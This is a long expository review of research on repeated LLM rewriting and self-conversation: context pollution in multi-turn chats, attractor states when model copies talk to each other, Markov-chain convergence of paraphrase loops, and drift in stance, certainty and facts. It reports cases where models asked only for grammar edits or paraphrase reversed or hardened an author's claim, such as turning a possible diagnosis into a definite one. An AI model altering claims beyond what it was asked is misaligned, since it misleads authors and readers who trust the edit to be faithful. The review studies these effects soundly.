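That average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, while 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. Tasks that required calling software functions improved by 0.22, but programming got worse by 0.13, probably because a later answer often needs the code in an earlier one. In a subset of conversations, padding the replacement text to the original length gave almost the same benefit, so the gain didn't come from a shorter prompt.

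Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one raised the final score. Earlier replies did slightly more harm than later ones, although the correlation was weak (−0.14), so first choices don't dominate these conversations as they do in the urn. Some of the improvements may be due to chance. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

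In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each user message in 350 real conversations with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the answers as good or improved them. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages made the answers modestly worse. About 36% of the user messages needed no history.

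In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original chat logs, so the models were mostly reading another chatbot's words. In another test, Huang and colleagues used each model's own earlier replies instead, and removing them often made little difference to quality.

A second model checked 729 answers by GPT-5.2 for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits wrongly carried over from earlier replies, and found it in 104 of them (14%). In the most common type, the model stuck to its earlier approach when the user had asked for something else. For instance, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, it wrote another version of the code instead.

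Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is otherwise unsurprising, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it hadn't written the unrelated text. The model apparently treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own.

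These experiments measured correctness and quality, not variety, so we still don't know whether a chatbot that starts with the trade argument for closing the high street goes on to mention fewer other arguments than it otherwise would have.

### Two copies of a model with nothing to do

A user normally brings new questions into a conversation. For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, Anthropic removed the user and had two copies of the model talk to each other in 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each. The conversations repeatedly turned to consciousness, gratitude and mysticism, a pattern the card calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One conversation began with full paragraphs about what it is like to be an AI and ended with single words and rows of spiral emojis.

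Some emoji were common across the conversations, while others were concentrated in a few extreme cases. A swirling-star emoji appeared in 65.5% of the conversations. The spiral appeared in only 16.5%. It averaged 15 per conversation across all 200, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

The lack of a task probably explains part of this. When Claude could end conversations with itself, it did so at turn 7 on average, so most of a 30-turn conversation came after the point where it would normally have stopped. The topic may also come from the setup. In the conversation about being an AI, the first message already raised consciousness, so the subject hadn't narrowed from something broader. Showing narrowing would require comparing the range of topics in the first turns with the range in the last.

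The model also reached the "bliss" state when it had work to do, so an empty conversation can't be the whole explanation. In automated safety tests with assigned tasks or roles, about 13% of conversations reached that state within 50 turns. In one, Claude went from planning a criminal network to writing about a "gateless gate".

Later results suggest that a model's training determines which topic it drifts toward. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers seven Claude models that received similar open-ended instructions. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35% of Opus 4's. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its own words were just a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%). If the lack of a task alone determined the topic, the models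 should have settled on the same one.

The "bliss" ending, which occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations, disappeared in version 4.5 and later, but other repetitive endings replaced it. For Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, between 57% and 66% of conversations shrank to single emojis. Mythos Preview kept writing coherent sentences, but 55% of its conversations ended in repetitive talk about being unable to end. All of these are Claude models, so the pattern may be more or less common in other models.

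### Why a new conversation works better than a reminder

In a conversation, unlike in a chain of rewrites, a wrong guess from the model's first reply stays in the prompt until the software shortens the history. The user's original facts stay there too.

New information doesn't reliably break the pattern. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, every message added information, and the models still went wrong. Repeating all the facts in a final message helped more, raising GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77. When the model got the same list of facts in a new conversation, it scored 91, so the earlier exchange lowered its score by about 14 points even after a complete reminder. Copying the facts into a new chat should work better than repeating them in the old one.

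Checking against an outside source is another option, but the evidence for it is thin. In *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), small models repeatedly revised their own last answer. A single outside check made the next revision change about 28% more of the text, but a larger change isn't necessarily an improvement.

Software could also remove only the replies that hurt performance. Huang and colleagues trained a program to decide, for each message, whether to include the earlier replies. It kept more than 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the text, so it mainly saved computation.

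A new conversation removes the influence of earlier replies, but it can't add views the model rarely gives. If the trade argument is by far the most probable answer about the high street, ten new chats may all begin with it.

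## Repeated rewriting and convergence in wording

A rewriting loop starts a new conversation each round. The model, the instruction and the decoding settings stay the same, and the model receives only the latest version of the text.

Because such a loop has no memory, it can seem easier to redirect than it is. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserting outside text into a rewriting loop seemed to redirect nearly every run, but only because the inserted text replaced the draft. When the model saw the outside text for one step and kept its draft, 12% to 32% of runs ended differently from a matching run without the outside text.

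### The loop as a table of probabilities

Each rewrite depends only on the latest version, so a table can describe the whole loop by listing the probability that the model turns any given text into any other. Mathematicians call the table a transition kernel and the resulting sequence of texts a Markov chain. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues use this description in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*.

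A real table would need a row for every possible text, but three phrasings are enough to show how it works. Suppose there are only three ways to word one objection to closing the high street:

- A: The closure would hurt deliveries.
- B: Closing the street would make deliveries harder.
- C: Deliveries would suffer if the street closed.

| Current version | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
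| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After many rewrites, the text is A with probability 0.75, B with probability 0.125, and C with probability 0.125, regardless of which phrasing came first. Further rewrites don't change these probabilities. For example, the probability of A after the next rewrite is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.75.

This table is equivalent to a process in which, each round, the model keeps the current phrasing with a probability of 20% and otherwise draws a phrasing at random according to the long-run probabilities. The chance that no draw has yet happened is 20% after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three.

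Variety can rise or fall, depending on the starting collection. The next table shows how entropy changes in two large collections of letters, one with equal numbers of A, B and C and one with only A. Entropy is measured in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| Starting collection | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of A, B and C | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
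| Only A | 0 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The same model with the same instruction makes a varied collection less varied and a uniform one more varied. Geng and colleagues note that entropy could never fall if the table's columns also summed to one. The column for A sums to 2 because the model usually rewrites all three phrasings as A. Any model that favours some phrasings has uneven column sums.

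The two collections also become harder to tell apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well samples distinguish a distribution X from a distribution Y:

D(X‖Y) = Σ X log<sub>2</sub>(X/Y).

The divergence between the all-A collection and the mixed one starts at 1.58 bits, then falls to 0.06 after one round of rewriting and 0.003 after two. Geng and colleagues prove that rewriting can never increase this divergence. The model receives only the current text, so it can't add information about which collection the text came from.

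A single chain can stay varied despite this contraction. During those two rounds, the entropy of the all-A collection rose from 0 to 1.04. Even after a chain has lost all trace of its start, it switches phrasing in about a third of rounds for as long as the loop runs. Two chains that both start from A later differ about 41% of the time. The real loops in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* diverged similarly. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of texts about 35% of the time, although those loops appended text instead of replacing it.

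The further the table's second-largest eigenvalue is below 1, the faster the starting text stops mattering. Here that eigenvalue is 0.2. A small gap between it and 1 can mean that there are two families of phrasings and that rewrites rarely lead from one to the other. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that the starting text's influence fades exponentially in a paraphrasing process confined to texts with the same content.

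Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always choosing the most probable phrasing. Every row of the table then leads to A, and A is a fixed point because rewriting leaves it unchanged. If the most probable rewrite of A were B, and that of B were A, the loop would alternate between them in a two-step cycle. Two chains, one starting at A and the other at B, would then remain distinguishable at every step, even though each used only two phrasings.

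### Fifteen paraphrases, two versions

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models that repeatedly paraphrase a sentence tend to alternate between two similar groups of versions. The researchers had eight models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote ten candidates, and the software passed the most probable one to the next round.

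One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh version, the filibuster was a "safeguard" that stopped a majority from "dominating" the minority. In the eighth, these words became "protection" and "overpowering". The ninth version went back to "safeguard" and "dominating", with one small change elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. They scored similarity as 1 minus the average edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters that differ. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. For comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32.

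A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove there is a cycle. Comparing every version with every other gives better evidence. Odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones, but the two groups differed.

The cycle probably arises because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. The most probable way for a model to rephrase B is then often to return to A. When Wang and colleagues showed the model both the current and previous versions and required a text that differed from each, the cycle became three steps long, as this explanation predicts.

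The alternation persisted when each round used a prompt chosen at random from four, when four models took turns, and when the temperature was raised as high as 1.5. Above that, the output turned into nonsense. Llama-3-8B became better at predicting other models' paraphrases as the rounds went on, so the models may tend to produce many of the same phrasings.

The effect of small edits between rounds depended on the type of edit. In a test on paragraphs, the researchers altered 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. In a separate test, instructing the model to vary its vocabulary and sentence structures lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

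Wang and colleagues recommend changing how the software selects the next version. Choosing a random candidate instead of the most probable one weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least probable candidate weakened it more, but the text strayed further from the original.

### Five hundred rounds with sampling

Geng and colleagues had no such selection step. They took the first sentence of each of 450 documents, divided equally among book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and had four models rephrase each sentence for 50 rounds. They ran the loop once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. A sentence counted as a repeat only if it matched an earlier one exactly.

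With greedy decoding, chains typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, it was still producing those two sentences at round 50. By then, with sampling and the same starting sentence, Llama-3.1-8B had reached a 36-word sentence about background information and a solid foundation for later events.

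The researchers then extended the sampled runs of GPT-4o-mini to 500 rounds.

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different sentences after 50 rounds | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Average number after 500 rounds | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with a new sentence in rounds 451–500 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Chains with at most three different sentences in rounds 451–500 | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

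Most chains therefore never settled on a fixed set of sentences, although new sentences became rarer. For film scripts, a new sentence appeared about every second round at first and about every sixth round after round 50. A chain counts in the third row even if its only change in the last 50 rounds was one new comma.

The chains kept returning to a small set of sentences. Geng and colleagues estimated a transition table for each chain from its first 250 rounds, listing sentences that had appeared at least five times separately and grouping the rest together. About ten sentences per chain met this threshold, and by this estimate they would make up 62% to 74% of the chain in the long run.

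The table predicted fairly well how long a chain would take to return to each core sentence. It was worse at predicting how often each sentence would appear in the second half. Assuming that the shares from the first half would continue gave better predictions, so the chains apparently hadn't reached a steady pattern even after hundreds of rounds.

### Polishing that comes to a stop

The loop settled much faster in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.5, a much newer model, polish the abstracts of 50 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, for ten rounds. They told it to write clearly and concisely, preserve every claim, and leave a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal.

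An abstract counted as stable once two rounds in a row each changed less than 2% of its text and altered its word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts became stable, after an average of 1.4 rounds at temperature 0 and 2.4 at the default temperature. At temperature 0, the first round changed 5.9% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the changes levelled off at a little under 1% per round.

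Many abstracts also reached what Wu and colleagues call an exact fixed point, a round that changes nothing. At the default temperature, 94% had at least one such round, but only 56% were unchanged in the last round. With sampling, the model may leave an abstract unchanged in one round and edit it in the next. At temperature 0, every abstract had an unchanged round, but four changed again in the last round, so that setting was evidently not fully deterministic.

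Rewriting seemed to improve the abstracts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten of them and preferred the final one every time. Its average clarity rating rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the originals to 4.7 after one round and 5.0 after ten, and it found no loss of technical accuracy. But this evidence is weak, because no human expert rated the abstracts and a language model may favor another model's style. The average conciseness rating also rose from 4.2 after the first round to 5.0 after the tenth, which seems a large increase for texts that hardly changed after the first few rounds.

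Computer code settles in a similar way. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files for readability over five rounds. The first round left 45% of the lines unchanged, and the fifth left 92%. The stable versions differed from the originals, even though the files came from a collection that aims to follow good practice. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73 and lost nearly all its inline comments. Copies that started with meaningless names or no comments also settled.

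### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the instruction. A model can't follow the instruction "rephrase this" by returning the same text, so a paraphrasing loop has no natural stopping point. Wu and colleagues' prompt explicitly allowed the model to stop. Wang and colleagues' polishing prompt didn't, and versions two rounds apart were very similar (0.86), which again looked like a cycle. Similarly, when Peitek and colleagues' prompt for rewriting code emphasised naming, the model sometimes renamed things back and forth.

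In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had one small model repeatedly rewrite the same sentence about music under two different instructions. When the model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural and keep its meaning, the text settled into a narrow range of meanings after about 20 rounds. When it was told to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the text was still changing widely in meaning after 50. This is only an illustration, since it covers one model and one sentence, but it shows how strongly the instruction can affect the outcome.

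Selecting among candidates probably explains why Wang and colleagues saw persistent cycles at a temperature of 0.6 while Geng and colleagues kept getting new sentences at 0.7. In the example with three phrasings, a single rewrite of B gives A 60% of the time. Ten independent rewrites include A at least once 99.99% of the time, and software that keeps the most probable candidate will then choose A. Choosing the most probable of ten candidates is therefore close to greedy decoding, which may also explain why raising the temperature did little to break the cycles.

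Long texts rarely repeat exactly, because every sentence has to match at once. If each of five sentences has an independent 80% chance of matching its earlier form, the whole paragraph matches only 33% of the time. Geng and colleagues also ran their loop on 450 paragraphs and found few exact repeats of a whole paragraph but many of single sentences, such as "Hooray for best friends!", which remained through all 50 rounds.

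The studies also define repetition differently. The table applies their measures to two imaginary chains. One alternates between the "begin" and "start" versions of the prologue sentence, and the other rewrites a 200-word abstract, changing one punctuation mark in a new place each round.

| Measure | Prologue sentence | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with any earlier version (Geng and colleagues) | Repeats from the second round | Never repeats |
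| Similarity to the version two rounds earlier (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | Just under 1 |
| Less than 2% change from the previous version (Wu and colleagues) | Never stable, since each round changes 20% | Stable from the start |

The abstract counts as new in every round by the first measure but has already converged by the third. Two findings are therefore compatible: most GPT-4o-mini chains still produced new sentences after 450 rounds, and all 50 abstracts became nearly stable within a few rounds.

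### Continuations, programs and self-written instructions

In some loops, the model continues its last output instead of rewriting it. To keep the input at a fixed length, the software drops the oldest tokens as the model adds new ones. With an input of 200 tokens and 50 new tokens per round, none of the original text remains after four rounds.

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, ran loops of this kind with several open models. When the starting passage came from the model's training data, the mix of words in the output drifted from the original more slowly than when the passage was new to the model. The model can partly reconstruct a passage it has memorised, such as a famous speech, which slows the drift.

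Some systems search for better programs by having a language model modify existing ones and keeping the best results. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) examined how programs change without this selection, by accepting every valid modification. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite modified small programs that steer an agent around a grid, in 150 chains of 300 steps.

They counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which record a program's structure but ignore details such as whether it turns left or right. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 skeletons and 270 programs on average. The programming language therefore allowed far more variety, so the narrowing came from the model. Many chains also contained two-step cycles, like those in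 paraphrasing.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how varied the programs were. In repeated runs, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 52 programs but only 1.7 skeletons. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as the conventional method. Variety also differed between models. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the ranking of models is tentative.

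Models also differ in when they stop revising. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model could test a draft in trial conversations, adopt it, or declare that no further change was needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared this in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit of 20 versions, and the model was still elaborating its prompt at version 101.

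A declaration does not establish a fixed point, because another revision might still have changed the text. The themes of honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and lasted through more than 100 revisions, although the words expressing them kept changing.

### Settled wording and the author's view

Wording can also converge while the author's view stays the same. Suppose the table of phrasings had six rows, three for letters against closing the high street and three for letters in favour. If rewriting always preserves the meaning, the letters on each side come to sound alike, but a letter that opposed the closure still opposes it after any number of rounds.

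Now suppose that 1% of rewrites turn an opposing letter into a supporting one, and none do the opposite. After 50 rounds, about 40% of the opposing letters would have become supporting ones. Edit distances and the number of different sentences could be almost the same in both cases. The 2% limit that Wu and colleagues used allows about four changed words in a 200-word abstract, and adding or removing a single "not" can reverse a claim.

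The three main experiments also followed each text separately, without comparing rewrites of different texts, so we can't tell from them whether different authors began to sound alike or make the same points.

Wang and colleagues give an example of repeated paraphrasing in which the wording moves back and forth while the claim changes. The original paragraph calls Australia the best country in the world. By the third paraphrase it is "one of the finest places in the world", and the stronger claim does not return in the next four versions.

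## What rewriting does to facts, claims and stance

Researchers have to compare the claims in the original and the rewrite to find out whether more than the wording has changed. Many have done this for a single rewrite, but few have tracked claims through repeated rewrites.

### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

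Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 were light users, who produced less than 40% of their text with it, and 27 were heavy users. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so a neutral share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%.

The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money might be more willing to let a model write the essay and also more likely to stay neutral, so the model may not have caused the whole difference. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 in the control group would avoid this problem. The neutral share would be about 34% higher among those with access if light users were neutral as often as the control group, but the difference could be much smaller if light users were unusually opinionated.

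Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. An author's approval is therefore a weak safeguard against a change of stance.

### Edits that point the same way

In their next experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had written a draft, received feedback from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Five prompts asked for a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion or expansion.

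They computed embeddings of every draft and revision, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in different directions, as one would expect if each student fixed different problems. The models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a region that contained no human essays. Completing and expanding the essays moved them furthest, but minimal edits and grammar corrections also moved them a long way.

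Essays that all move the same distance in the same direction remain as different from one another as before, so a common direction alone doesn't show narrowing. They become more alike only if the ones far from the destination move further than the ones near it. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays were also less diverse, but embeddings mix style with content, and much of the change was in style. Even with minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

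Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so America may not be ready for them. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. This is nearly the opposite of the student's claim, yet Haiku still concluded that America isn't ready. The expert feedback in the prompt may have encouraged changes beyond grammar, although the models also made large changes without that feedback.

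Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5-mini's version still supported them but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. A stance label would be the same for both versions, although the rewrite loses most of the opposing case.

The essays about money became more neutral, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited essays about cars as moving towards support for the technology. If both are right, the direction of the change depends on the topic. However, the evidence that conclusions changed in the car essays consists of examples, not a count.

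*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports, for each model and topic, how many texts changed from in favour to against after one rewrite, and how many changed the other way. But the main analysis excludes these texts, so it covers only rewrites that kept the author's side.

### Personal stories and student essays

Models also push the style of personal stories in a common direction. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models moved all 13 measures of style the same way. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made little difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%.

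Rewriting increased the variety within each story, with vocabulary becoming 53% more diverse on one measure. But the models made similar changes to all the stories, so the stories became more alike in style, which scoring each one separately would have missed. A program that used style alone to match each rewrite to its original among the 300 stories was right 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4 and less than 2% of the time for the other two models.

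The rewrites also changed how the narrators related to events, using fewer causal words such as "because", more abstract nouns and more phrases such as "looking back". Van Nuenen says the content largely survived, citing an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the embeddings of originals and rewrites. That may overstate how much survived, because adding "I now realize" to a person's account of being unable to stop crying claims an understanding that the person did not express.

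*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) found that AI rewriting reduced the variety of student essays on some features but not all. GPT-5-mini rewrote each of 1,375 essays, about either car-free cities or the US Electoral College, three times with different prompts: to improve the essay, to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored the essays from 1 to 5 on several features. The table shows the change in the variance of the scores, where a negative number means the essays became more alike.

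| Feature | Improve | Strengthen and add counterarguments | Rewrite in its own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The essays' scores for logical connections converged after rewriting. With the "improve" prompt, the average score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the third of essays with the weakest connections, and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the third with the strongest. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.40 to 0.05.

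The last row measures viewpoints within each essay, so although it appears to count against a narrowing of perspective, it doesn't show whether the students' views became more or less varied as a group. If the model added the same point about bus services to half of the essays, their scores would spread out even though the collection had gained only one viewpoint. The instruction does seem to matter, since the average viewpoint score rose from 1.6 to 3.4 when the prompt asked for counterarguments, but only to about 2 with the other prompts.

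*CLEAR* (2025) counted premises, the statements that support a conclusion, in argumentative texts before and after models improved them, and found far fewer afterwards. But the count was by sentence, and the rewrites tended to merge sentences, so some premises may have survived without being counted separately.

### From a possibility to a conclusion

A rewrite can also keep a claim but make it sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared how certain the versions sounded. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual rater's did.

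Between 37.5% and 64% of the models' paraphrases of scientific findings differed in certainty from the original. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. The facts are nearly the same, but a reader no longer learns that other diagnoses remain possible.

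In medical text, the effect grew with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one pass and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass.

### How to find an attractor

A single rewrite can give a misleading idea of where a loop will end up. In one of Perez and colleagues' telephone games, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one pass, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

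They ran these games with six models and 20 starting texts, five times for each combination of model, text and instruction. They scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To estimate where a score was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value after 50 rounds from its value in the human text:

final score = a + s × initial score.

Putting the final score back into the formula predicts the result of another 50 rounds. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating this moves the predicted score towards a/(1 − s), the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

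Suppose a is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.10, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.4 to 0.56. If s were 1, every text would shift by the same amount and the gap would stay at 1.4.

Asking the model to continue the text produced the strongest attractors, followed by asking it to take inspiration from the text. Asking it to rephrase the text produced the weakest. This makes sense because a continuation doesn't have to repeat anything from the earlier text, and the next model sees only the continuation. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its scores quickly gathered near zero.

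Strength measures how little a chain's final score depends on its starting score, which is not quite the same as narrowing. If the final scores were random, the line would be flat and the estimated strength would be 1, even if the scores varied widely. This may partly explain why a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and inspiration. A straight line can also show only one attractor, whereas the positivity scores of both Llama models clustered around two values.

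These properties are different from stance. If a model rewrites a furious letter against closing the high street as a polite one, the letter becomes less toxic but can still make the same claim.

### Facts that disappear and facts that appear

Repeated translation damages facts more clearly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a passing car. When Llama-3.1-8B translated the story through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus by the tenth round. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation and the story included an explosion.

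To measure accuracy, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each version into individual facts and check them against the original text. This detects false additions but not omissions, because a version with only one correct fact left could get a perfect score.

The damage depended heavily on the language. For news stories, the measured rate of decline through Thai was 4.5 times the rate through French with Llama, and 5.4 times with Mistral-7B. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training.

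Chains through more languages lost accuracy sooner. When each round passed through French and Thai, with the translations split between Llama and Mistral, 6.3% of the facts in the tenth version were supported by the original. Adding Chinese and German, with the same models, lowered this to 5.4%. Both chains were at about 4% by the hundredth round. The longer chain was not necessarily worse per translation, because ten of its rounds required 50 translations instead of 30.

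Lower temperatures preserved accuracy better. At temperatures close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, probably because the text had reached a fixed point or a short cycle. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. However, greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, made changes in certainty more common in *From 'May' to 'Is'*.

A stricter prompt telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details also helped. Accuracy fell even when models repeatedly rephrased text without translating it, and it had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably make fewer errors.

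To count omissions, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation and listed 26 details in it. They gave the article to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the whole chain 100 times.

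On average, 8.8 of the 26 details remained. Names and other central details lasted longest. Percentages and quotations disappeared quickly, as did a group of details that included hedges and a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

The timing of the losses suggests that the model consistently kept some details and dropped others, rather than losing them at random. If every detail had the same small chance of disappearing at each step, a chain that ended with 8.8 details would still have about 21 after 20 steps. In the experiment, most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps, and the total then levelled off at about nine.

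Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along texts with several viewpoints. Strong arguments survived, while weaker but valid ones disappeared. Texts that began with different levels of certainty ended up moderately confident. This is compatible with the rise in certainty in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, because a shift towards moderate confidence would make hedged text sound more certain, and half of the medical sentences in that study were chosen because they contained hedges or similar markers.

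People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals. They also remembered fewer facts and noticed less balance. These are the most direct results on perspective, but the model was asked for the important parts, so it was partly following instructions when it left out weaker arguments.

### Can a model improve its own answer?

Rewriting could widen a text's perspective if the model used each pass to identify what was missing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second look makes an answer more accurate, which is a simpler question. People and models first answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to change it. One task used multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, and another involved guessing a film review's rating from 1 to 10.

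For the multiple-choice questions, Tao and colleagues measured information gain in bits. If p is the probability of a correct answer before the revision and q is the probability after it, the gain is log<sub>2</sub>(q/p). A model that goes from four correct runs out of ten to eight gains one bit. As they acknowledge, this restates accuracy, but it allows comparisons between tasks.

Five models barely improved on the multiple-choice questions and got worse on the film ratings, where their mean squared error rose by 5% to 29%. People improved on both tasks. Some of the models' decline came from the prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. Telling them to revise only if they found a specific error reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

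Tao and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to revise the multiple-choice answers up to five times. Nearly all of the change in accuracy came with the first revision. Seeing an answer from a stronger model helped only the first time.

All five models' explanations for their answers also became more typical after revision. Their embeddings moved closer to the average for explanations the same model gave when it answered independently, while people's explanations moved slightly away from their average. If the same happens with opinions, asking a model to reconsider an unusual argument would tend to produce a more typical one.

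Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own answer. This must be true in one sense, because the first answer depends only on the question, the model and chance, so it contains no new evidence. But a second look can still help if the first attempt didn't make full use of the question, as when a student checks a sum. People in the experiment improved under the same conditions as the models, so the lack of new evidence can't be the whole reason the models failed.

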